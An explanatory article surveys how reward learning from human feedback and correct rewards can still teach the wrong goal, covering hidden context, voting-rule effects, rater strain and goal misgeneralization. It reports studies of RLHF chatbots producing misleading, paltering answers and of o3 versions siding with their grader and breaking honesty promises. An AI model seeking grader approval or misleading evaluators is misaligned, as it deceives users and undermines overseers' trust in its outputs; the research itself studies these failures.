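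The finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models still stands, but the critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such models, since a developer would normally give both the policy and the reward model the text the question is about. The experiment is better evidence of what happens when nobody in the training process can check the answer.

A later study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), compared a chatbot before and after RLHF on four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. All four kinds also became more frequent in a marketplace test. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether evaluators missed the misleading language or noticed it and did not mind.

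### Close calls and hidden differences

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* showed that comparisons alone cannot distinguish a small difference between two answers from a large one that few people notice. It also proves that the number of comparisons needed to find the better answer grows at least in proportion to 1/β², where β is the level of attention. At a tenth of the attention, the minimum is about 100 times as high, and if people give the difference no attention, no number is enough.

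Uneven attention can cause a reward model to rank two answers in the wrong order even when most people prefer the better answer in every pair. Suppose the true rewards of answers A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. People prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. They prefer A to C only 60% of the time, because C's faults are hard to notice next to A. The Bradley–Terry model converts these percentages into reward differences of about 0.4, 2 and 0.4. No set of rewards fits all three differences, because the first two imply that A leads C by 2.4. When all pairs are equally common, the best fit gives A a reward of 0.98, B 1.11 and C 0. The reward model then ranks B above A, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't correct the error.

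The study found a small inconsistency of this sort in 15,001 votes between pairs of 32 chatbots. About 4.2% of the variation in the results was circular, meaning no single score per chatbot could account for it. Chance would produce 2.5%. Uneven attention could cause this, and so could combining different people's judgments of different questions.

The study also suggests recording how long people take to choose. In an earlier experiment, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so their response times contained information about the size of the difference that a single choice did not. But these people could see the difference between the bars, whereas someone who doesn't know about a drug interaction has no reason to hesitate over an answer that leaves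 it out.

### When the learner has to guess too

The learner may also see only part of what happened. A chatbot, for example, can read a user's messages but cannot observe what the user has understood. "Fine" may mean something different after a good explanation than after three failed ones, but a reward model that reads only the latest message cannot tell the two cases apart. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse a learner that estimates the probability of each hidden state from the whole history, using a learned model of how states change and which observations they produce. The learner then uses these estimates to fit a reward to people's comparisons.

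The proven upper bound on the error in the learned reward has three parts. The first shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The second comes from errors in the learned model of the hidden states. More comparisons do not reduce it, but it can shrink if the learner improves that model with more recorded histories, which need no human judgments. The third comes from a penalty that keeps the calculation stable.

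Because each estimate builds on the previous one, errors could grow over a long conversation. Zolnouri and Cayci give a condition under which the expected error stays below

$$\frac{\text{error added per step}}{1 - \alpha}$$

where α is less than 1 and is smaller when the hidden state depends less on its own past. If α is 0.75, for example, the total stays below four times the error that one step adds. Their analysis assumes that people judge each history by the best inference anyone could draw from it, so it does not cover evaluators who trust a misleading log.

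### Judging by what comes next

Evaluators who see everything can still give misleading feedback, because their choices depend partly on what they expect to happen afterwards. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She would make the same choice whether she likes vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. Her assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

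Marklund and colleagues assume that people compare two short clips by adding each clip's rewards to the value of its last state, which is the future reward they expect from there. Standard reward learning assumes that only the rewards within the clip count. Marklund and colleagues consider the case where each pair of clips shows two single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states. They prove that the learned reward then equals each state's value plus a constant, so the learner treats every useful step towards a goal as a goal in itself.

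A small error of this kind can completely change the best policy. Suppose an agent waits 100 steps on average for an opportunity, takes one unpleasant step with a reward of −1, reaches a goal worth 100, and starts again. It earns 99 points every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward for the unpleasant step is 5, because it leads to the goal. Under the learned reward, going on to the goal earns (100 + 5)/102, or 1.03 per step, but staying at the unpleasant step earns 5 per step. The trained agent stays there forever, earning a true reward of −1 per step. Any learned reward above about 1 for the unpleasant step would have the same effect.

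Something similar happened in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high when the agent climbed the ladder, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung instead of fetching the key. The people who judged the clips could see everything relevant, and they were right that the ladder led to the key.

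In the proof, the evaluators' expectations are also exactly right, and the error comes from how the learner interprets their choices. Marklund and colleagues expect longer clips to produce a mixture of reward and value, which can still lead to the same failure. Mistaken expectations are a separate problem. If Alice wrongly believes that vegetables will cure an illness, she will choose them even with complete information about both dishes.

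## What if the missing variable is what the evaluator wanted?

Alice's assistant saw her choose vegetables but not her reason for choosing them. When someone asks a chatbot a question, their reason for asking also affects how they phrase it, so one hidden variable can cause both missing information and a spurious correlation. Suppose nurses and patients ask about the same medicine. Nurses usually write its generic name and prefer a dosage table, while patients usually write the brand name and prefer plain language. If nobody records who is asking, the reward model learns to favour dosage tables whenever the prompt contains the generic name.

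The generic name doesn't make a dosage table useful, so this is a spurious correlation. But the name is also the best available clue to a missing variable. If nurses write 90% of the prompts with the generic name, the other 10% get the wrong kind of answer, no matter how many comparisons developers collect. That share will rise if pharmacies start printing generic names in large letters and patients copy them.

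In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such a variable hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. In their main example, a company trains a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This benefits most users slightly but greatly harms those who need the grant to afford college.

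### How pooled choices become an election

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove what a reward model learns when it pools people with different hidden contexts. They assume unlimited comparisons, with every pair of answers equally common, and a model that can give each answer any reward. The learned rewards then rank the answers by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. If p(a, b) is the share of people who prefer answer a to answer b, and there are n answers, then

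$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a, b)$$

where p(a, a) counts as one half. The reason is that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards predict the right total number of wins for each answer:

$$\sum_{b} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat{r}(a) - \hat{r}(b))}} = \sum_{b} p(a, b)$$

The left side increases with the reward of a, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher reward.

The resulting order can differ from the order by average reward. The table uses the numbers from one of their proofs, but the users are invented.

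| Users | Share | Technical explanation | Plain summary | One-line reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| General readers | 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| People in a hurry | 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average reward | | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The technical explanation has by far the highest average and wins 60% of comparisons with either of the other answers. But the Bradley–Terry model gives it a reward of 1.03, against 1.17 for the plain summary and 0 for the one-line reply, so training would favour the summary. The summary scores higher because it beats the one-line reply 90% of the time. The specialists' strong preference has no extra influence, since a reward of 10 wins no more comparisons than a reward of 3.1 would.

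The technical explanation here is a Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other option head-to-head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda rule can fail to choose such an option. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines the Borda score as an average over the answers that appear in the comparisons, so the result also depends on which answers people see. In this example, the summary leads only if one-line replies make up more than a quarter of those answers. Developers could therefore reverse the ranking by changing the mix of answers, without changing anyone's preferences.

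Raters can also change the winner by misreporting their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda rule can reward them for doing so. If the specialists falsely claimed to prefer the one-line reply to the summary, the summary's count would fall to 0.40 and the reply's would rise to 0.53. The specialists' favourite, still at 0.57, would then win.

Pooling does no such harm if hidden context only adds independent random variation of the same kind to every answer's reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the learned ranking then matches the ranking by average reward. They also caution that the average isn't always the better guide, because a few people with extreme preferences can influence it greatly.

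No method can always recover the average from comparisons. Suppose answer A is worth 0 to everyone, and answer B is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half. B's average is 1, so B is better. If B were instead worth 1 and −3, its average would be −1 and A would be better. If people always choose the answer they prefer, half choose A in both cases, so the data are identical, even if we record which half each person belongs to. Recording this would help if people's choices were noisy in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes, because each group's percentages would then show how strongly it felt.

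Asking people to pick the best of three answers provides more information than asking them to choose between two. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies a population whose rewards for different answers follow a joint normal distribution. Suppose three answers are equally good on average. If people's rewards for them are unrelated and vary equally, each answer wins a third of three-way choices. If two of the answers are nearly identical, they get about a quarter each and the other gets half. People choosing between any two of the answers split evenly in both cases, so only three-way choices distinguish the cases. The paper proves that three-way choices determine both the averages and the correlations, apart from the overall level and scale. This result relies on the normal distribution. Without that assumption, three-way choices would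 not reveal how strongly people prefer an answer, because they record only which one each person likes best.

### Learning a spread of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. In one version, the model outputs an average μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and predicts that people prefer a to b with probability

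$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version gives a probability to each of ten evenly spaced rewards. The spread represents disagreement due to hidden context, so it need not shrink as data accumulate.

They tested the method on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A model trained on both kinds of label has no information about which standard a rater used. The test included 187 jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, each paired with one safe answer and one harmful one. The cautious versions in the table rank each answer by the first percentile of its predicted reward distribution, a level that the reward should exceed 99% of the time.

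| Reward model | Labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

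Learning a distribution helped only after the researchers also changed how they used it. Suppose a safe answer has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while a harmful but helpful one has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The harmful answer has the higher average, but its first percentile is about −2.5, compared with −1.2 for the safe answer.

This kind of caution penalises any answer people disagree about. For the admissions chatbot, it could penalise information about the Pell Grant, which would make the original problem worse. Developers would have to find out what the disagreement was about before deciding how to respond, and Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend examining such cases individually.

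The method can also detect signs of missing information in a whole dataset. The researchers calculated r², the share of the variation in reward that comes from differences between the answers' averages rather than from the spread around each average. In the version that estimates an average and a spread for each answer, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. A low value suggests that a variable is missing but doesn't identify it.

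### When the prompt gives away the aim

In the original HH-RLHF data, the type of prompt usually indicated whether the rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. Most prompts in the helpfulness part were harmless requests, and most in the harmlessness part were attempts to elicit harmful behaviour. Models trained on both parts learned to recognise the type of prompt and apply the matching standard. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the original raters, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

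Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied the link that this relabelling removed. They varied how often the objective, helpfulness or harmlessness, matched the type of prompt in the training data. They then tested reward models on both matched and mismatched cases, such as a harmful request with answers judged by helpfulness. They compared three designs, all of which received the objective as an input:

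- a standard model that treated the objective as one more input;
- a model with shared layers and a separate output for each objective; and
- a model that also included a classifier trained to guess the objective from the shared layers, while those layers learned to make it fail.

Separating the objective from the prompt made the reward model more robust on mismatched cases, as long as the training data contained some. When it contained none, all three designs scored below 55% on mismatched cases, where guessing would score 50%. The training data then had no examples of anyone judging a harmful request by helpfulness, so nothing in it showed whether the objective or the prompt should determine the preference.

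Because the models received the objective, the study mainly tests what happens when overlap is poor. If the objective were hidden, the model would have a different problem. It would have no way to determine which standard to apply, even if the objective were unrelated to the type of prompt, as with Siththaranjan and colleagues' relabelled data. A dataset therefore needs to record people's aims and include different kinds of prompt for the same aim.

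Some methods use the prompt as a clue on purpose. *MiCRo* (2025) assumes that the population consists of K hidden groups, each with its own reward, and that the prompt x helps to predict which group a comparison came from:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\, \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_k(x,a) - r_k(x,b))}}$$

For a prompt with the generic name of a medicine, the weight on nurses would ideally be 0.9. That weight is still wrong for the patient who copied the name from the box. But if the method separated the two groups correctly, it would have kept a reward for patients, which the chatbot could use once the patient explained who they were.

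### Breaking the link between aim and prompt

Developers could assign prompts to raters at random instead of asking people to judge answers to their own questions. A rater's aim or expertise would then be unrelated to the prompt, which satisfies unconfoundedness. This would show what the whole population prefers, but not necessarily what the people who ask a given question prefer. Nurses write 90% of the generic-name prompts, but if they are only 5% of the population, random assignment would make the learned reward for those prompts reflect mostly patients' tastes. Without a record of who is asking, the confounded data would serve most actual users better. Randomisation is more useful if developers also record each rater's profession, because the data then show how each profession rates answers to each prompt.

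A simpler option is to ask people what they wanted. A rater who writes "I needed the dose for a child" supplies a variable that the comparison leaves out. This works only if the reward model can use the information, as was true of the reasons that helped robots ignore a cube's colour. The chatbot must also be able to get the information later, by asking the user or inferring it from the conversation.

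Researchers have also proposed instrumental variables, which in the airline example separated the staff's pricing rule from hidden costs. Frauen and colleagues cite *Aligning as Debiasing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) as an attempt to use them to remove confounding from alignment. Fokoué suggests using them to separate a response's quality from its length, formatting and confident tone. The instrument would have to change quality without changing those surface features. But in Fokoué's diagram the features are effects of the response, so an instrument that changed the response as a whole would generally change them too.

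For preferences about jargon, a possible instrument is a hidden instruction to use technical terms, which developers add to randomly chosen prompts. The instruction is unrelated to who is asking, so developers can divide its effect on people's ratings by its effect on the number of technical terms. But different people respond differently to jargon. Suppose each extra term adds 2 points to an answer's rating from experts, who are 20% of users, and subtracts 1 point for everyone else. The population average is −0.4. If the instruction adds three terms to answers for experts but only one to answers for others, the estimate is

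$$\frac{0.2 \times 3 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 \times (-1)}{0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1} \approx 0.29$$

Jargon would appear popular even though most people dislike it, because the instruction affects the experts' answers most. Frauen and colleagues describe two other approaches as open research. Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden influence would have to be to change a conclusion, and partial identification gives a range of possible values instead of one.

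### Raters under strain

An unrecorded influence on a rater's choice may have nothing to do with what anyone wants. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress or exposure to distressing material could change which answers raters prefer. They suggest that strained raters might favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. They give a plan for testing this hypothesis but report no direct evidence that strain has affected preference data. The evidence of strain itself comes mainly from content moderation.

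In their model, collecting more labels might not remove such a bias. If a fraction f of judgments come from raters in an altered state, and that state changes the probability of choosing an answer by δ, the overall probability changes by fδ. With illustrative values of f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the learned reward difference rises from 0 to 0.12. Training with a KL penalty of strength τ = 0.1 would then multiply the odds of the favoured answer by about 3.3.

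Shared working conditions could also make raters' errors similar. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and their errors have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. This correlation makes the average bias harder to measure, though it doesn't increase it. Raters who share a bias may also agree and so pass checks that look for disagreement.

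The most direct prediction is that raters' preference for unconditional support grows the longer they are exposed to distressing content. Testing this requires companies' internal records of individual raters. Outsiders could test whether chatbots are unusually supportive when prompts concern crisis or loneliness but not when they are neutral. A positive result would be weak evidence, since a developer might want exactly this behaviour, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge. The hypothesis would lose support if raters' choices stayed stable over time after accounting for changes in topics, chatbots and instructions.

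### When does disagreement count as an error?

Developers would want to correct for strain but learn a nurse's preference for dosage tables, and the choices alone may not show which of these influenced them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates how attentive each user is by showing them answers from a stronger and a weaker language model. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model's answers more often, while careless ones may choose at random. But a careful user who likes the weaker model's plainer style could appear inattentive.

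Whether such a user is wrong depends on why developers asked. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgment to new cases, provide evidence about a fact or a community's views, or exercise authority on behalf of the public. The table gives Coyne's examples and what disagreement means in each.

| Question | Raters' role | What disagreement means |
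|---|---|---|
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | Some raters are wrong |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about a community's views | The community is divided, and the size of the division is part of the answer |
| Should a chatbot say who won a disputed election, or refuse? | Authority | A fair procedure has to settle the matter |
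| Should its tone be excited or neutral? | Extension of the designers' judgment | Some raters have misjudged what the designers want |

If 60% of raters give one answer about a dose and 40% give another, developers should look for raters with more expertise. A vote among the existing raters may be defensible, but the minority's preference for a wrong dose deserves no weight. If raters split the same way on whether a word is offensive, removing the minority would falsify the result. Coyne therefore recommends against measuring quality by agreement between raters when the raters represent a population or exercise authority.

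Developers have used raters in different roles, sometimes within one project. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early chatbot model trained by RLHF, to their own preferences, and they tended to reject candidate raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them by agreement. Coyne notes that vague instructions can leave some raters trying to apply company policy while others give their own opinion or guess at the community's. Each rater's interpretation of the task then becomes hidden context too, which clearer instructions could remove.

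When raters do exercise authority, someone should justify choosing the Borda rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that developers could train a model to predict the share of people who prefer each answer in a pair, then apply another voting rule to these predictions. The Copeland rule, which counts how many other answers each one beats by a majority, would choose the technical explanation in the earlier example.

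Coyne proposes collecting judgments separately for each kind of question, with different raters, instructions and ways of combining the judgments. Developers would still have to decide how much weight to give each result when they conflict, such as when a factually correct answer offends many people. However, a chatbot that knows whether a nurse or a patient is asking can give each the answer they want, so no vote is needed between them.

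## Can a system learn the wrong goal from a correct reward?

Even when a game awards points for exactly what its designers want, a policy can learn to pursue a different goal that earned the same points throughout training. In what researchers call goal misgeneralization, the policy keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the best-known example. They used CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels with different layouts, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still made its way skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored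 the coin.

Running right and fetching the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favor either behavior. The researchers then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in some levels. Doing so in only 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further.

The exceptions have to contradict the false rule clearly, though. In a maze game, the agent had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. The researchers gradually enlarged the region around the corner where the cheese could appear, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Heading for the corner probably still brought it close to the cheese most of the time.

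Counting coins can hide the fact that an agent has learned the wrong goal, because an agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a simple program that only moved and jumped right got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

It is also hard to say exactly which goal the agent learned. Besides the policy, the training method uses a critic, which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimate was highest near the end wall and that a visible coin made no discernible difference to it, so the critic had learned to value the wall. But the policy had learned to move right. When they made the wall passable, the policy carried on through it all 114 times it got there.

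An agent can also mistake a means for an end, as the reward learner did with the ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In another of the games, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

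### A coin the agent cannot see

The reward in CoinRun was correct and the coin was on the screen, so the agent's mistake came from a spurious correlation. Now suppose the coin is invisible. Each level ends in a fork with an upper and a lower platform, and the agent can reach only one of them. The last column of the table shows how often the agent would succeed in new levels where the coin is equally likely to be on either platform.

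| Coin in training | Visible? | Best rule in training | Success in new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on the upper platform | yes | "go up" and "go to the coin" tie | 50% or 100% |
| On the lower platform in 2% of levels | yes | go to the coin | 100% |
| On the lower platform in 2% of levels | no | go up | 50% |
| On the lower platform in 50% of levels | no | nothing beats a guess | 50% |

A few levels with the coin on the lower platform are enough to make "go to the coin" a better rule than "go up", but only if the agent can see the coin. If the coin is invisible, "go up" is still the best rule available and is right 98% of the time. Moving the coin to the lower platform in half the levels removes the false cue, since training no longer favours the upper platform. The agent still can't tell where an invisible coin is, so it has to guess. In a place where the coin was always on the lower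 platform, guessing would succeed half the time, while "go up" would always fail.

If the agent could return from an empty platform and try the other, it could get the missing information by acting, and training with moved coins would teach it to do so. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that could have got missing information this way but did not. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that it could not see and that changed each episode. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one, and its inputs included the reward it had just received. During training, a partner bot visited the spheres in the right order, so the agent learned to follow the bot.

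When the researchers replaced the bot with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and lost more and more reward, though standing still would usually have earned about zero. The bot's path had been a clue to a hidden variable, the order of the spheres, and the agent could have told from its losses that the clue had become unreliable. But the bot had never been wrong in training, so the agent had not learned to stop following it and explore. Shah and colleagues contrast this with a test in which they turned the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map, which was a failure of skill because it no longer pursued any goal competently.

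### Choosing levels by regret

In CoinRun, the researchers knew which levels would expose the wrong goal because they had designed the correlation. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues look for a training method that finds such levels without anyone identifying the false cue.

They first prove why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1 and that training stops once the policy's average reward is within 0.03 of the best possible. If the two goals conflict in only 2% of levels, a policy that fails in all of them loses at most 0.02, so training may stop there. Their alternative uses regret, the difference between the reward a policy π earns in a level θ and the most that any policy could earn there:

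$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta)$$

A policy's regret in a level is the difference between the best possible expected reward there and the policy's own. Minimax regret training searches for the policy whose largest regret in any level is smallest. A policy that ignores the coin has a regret of up to 1 in the levels where the coin matters, however rare they are. If the policy can observe everything relevant and training gets within 0.03 of the minimax optimum, its average reward is within 0.03 of the best possible for any mixture of the levels.

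In practice, a second program called the adversary searches for levels with high regret and trains the policy on them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on random levels in three small grid worlds:

- In the first, the cheese was usually in a corner, and ordinary training led to the wrong goal until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. Every version of the regret method worked with 1%.
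- In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. Ordinary training already worked with about 1% of exceptions.
- The third was a version of the keys and chests game, where ordinary training again needed about 10%.

These thresholds show that the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule. The most advanced adversary could edit levels as well as reuse them. When it also received the exact maximum reward for each level, it prevented the problem in all three worlds, even when only one training level in 100,000 was an exception.

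Outside such small worlds, nobody knows the maximum reward, so the adversary estimates it from the highest reward the agent has ever earned in that level. This can fail badly. If an agent that overvalues keys has never done well in a level with few chests, the estimated maximum for that level is low, and so is the estimated regret. In the keys and chests game, the most advanced adversary did worse with this estimate than ordinary training did. An adversary also cannot select exceptions it never encounters, so when the training levels contained none, the method worked only if edits to the levels could create them.

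The method also depends on the reward being correct in the unusual levels it selects, where a learned reward is most likely to be wrong. When information is missing, the method changes what the policy does but doesn't supply the information. With the invisible coin, always going up has a regret of 1 whenever the coin is on the lower platform, while choosing at random has a regret of 0.5 in every level. Minimax regret therefore favours choosing at random, just as group DRO produced a 50% chance of ice cream in both towns. In a game where the coin is on the upper platform 98% of the time, choosing at random would cut the success rate from 98% to 50%.

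### Searching the web to solve an equation

Language-model agents can also pick up false cues from a reward. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot that could search the web or run Python code. Its training set had 500 factual questions, for which searching helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which code helps. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1. In each training run, the researchers added a cue to all the factual questions and none of the mathematics problems. The three cues were text that looked like a label from a web index, a tag reading "reference", and an instruction to mark the final answer in a certain format.

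They then gave the chatbot new mathematics problems with and without the cue. The table shows how often it searched the web, first without the cue and then with it.

| Cue | Hard problems | School problems |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
| Answer format | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |
| Reference tag | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |

The prompt contained the problem, so the chatbot had enough information to determine that a search was pointless. An ordinary test might also have missed the fault. On school problems, the web-index label increased searches by 39 percentage points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, because the chatbot could ignore what it found and still answer correctly.

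The effect depended on how reliable the cue was in training. When 80% of the questions with the answer-format cue were factual, the cue still increased searches on hard problems by 11.7 points. At 70%, it made no difference. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

When the researchers instead added cues that suggested programming to the mathematics problems, the chatbot's use of Python on factual questions did not rise comparably. The researchers think this is because the chatbot had not learned the mathematics task. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy in mathematics stayed at 45–50%. When they added the programming cues to factual questions, which the chatbot did learn, searches on mathematics problems rose by at most 3.5 points, so the cue also seems to need some natural connection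 with the tool. But they compared only one task that the chatbot learned with one that it didn't, and the two tasks also differed in subject and tool.

To reduce the problem, the researchers had a second language model judge whether each use of a tool was necessary to answer the question. The new reward was

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of unnecessary tool calls})$$

With this penalty, the chatbot searched on at most 0.3% of mathematics problems, whether or not they had the cue. Its accuracy on school problems with the cue was 92–93%, compared with 82–86% without the penalty. However, a chatbot that never searched would do just as well on this test. A fuller test would also check that the chatbot still searched when a factual question required it.

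The original reward is also less clearly correct than the one in CoinRun. If the designers wanted to avoid needless searches, a reward for correct answers alone left out part of what they wanted, and the penalty added it. The judge can identify needless searches because the question usually makes clear which tool is necessary. It could not do so reliably if the need for a search depended on information it lacked, such as whether a fact had changed since its training.

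### When the correlate is the grader's approval

Moving the coin works because it creates levels in which the two goals earn different rewards. This may be impossible if the false goal is to get high reward from the grader, the program or model that assigns it, because the same grader also assigns the reward in any new situation developers add. An agent that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns as much as one that shares the developers' goal when the grader rewards what they intend, and more when the grader makes a mistake.

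Researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on what it believes its grader rewards. Because such a model may behave well throughout training, watching it is not enough to identify it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore intervene on the belief. They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One set describes a grader that rewards a certain style of code and users who prefer the opposite style, and the other set reverses the two. If R is the share of programs written in that style, the measure is

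$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader for, users against}) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader against, users for})$$

where logit R is the logarithm of R/(1 − R). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The documents have to set the two against each other because a model that learns only what the grader rewards may infer that users want the same thing. In early tests without this contrast, the method could not tell whom a model had learned to please. With it, the method gave the right answer for models that the researchers had deliberately trained to please graders, users or the developer's leadership.

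They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during one reinforcement learning run that trained capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete its task only by lying. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers completing the task |
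|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

Changing what the model believed about its grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the earlier version and multiplied them by about 68 in the later one. In 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on average, although the strength of the trend varied by test. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and the developer's leadership, the results changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

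The experiment shows that beliefs about the grader affected what these versions did. It does not show how the finished o3 behaves after safety training, or whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues did not compare more and less varied training, so their claim that variety may fail to remove reward-seeking rests on argument rather than experiment. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a replication attempt, found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. Training on automatically checked tasks therefore does not always produce the trend seen in o3.

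Developers might try to separate the two goals with decoys. In one of the study's examples, a user asks for an odd number, a note in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even numbers, and a late version of o3 follows the note. Developers could reward the odd number in such cases. That would teach the model to stop relying on notes about graders, but a model that had learned what the real grader rewards would also pass this training.

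### Does variety make reward-seeking more likely?

A trait can spread during training even if the reward function never mentions it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a simulation where the reward depends only on an answer's quality. Traits that accompanied quality became more common, and traits that accompanied its absence became rarer. The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, describes the change in a trait's average frequency:

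$$\Delta \bar{s} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, s)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here s is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 otherwise, w is the factor by which training multiplies the answer's weight, and w̄ is the average of w. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are good, and that 70% of the good answers and 30% of the bad ones sound confident. If training doubles the weight of good answers, the covariance of s and w is 0.1 and w̄ is 1.5, so the share of confident answers rises by 0.1/1.5, from 50% to about 57%. If training eventually removes all the bad answers, the share reaches 70%.

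*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to predict when training will select for reward-seeking, and hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

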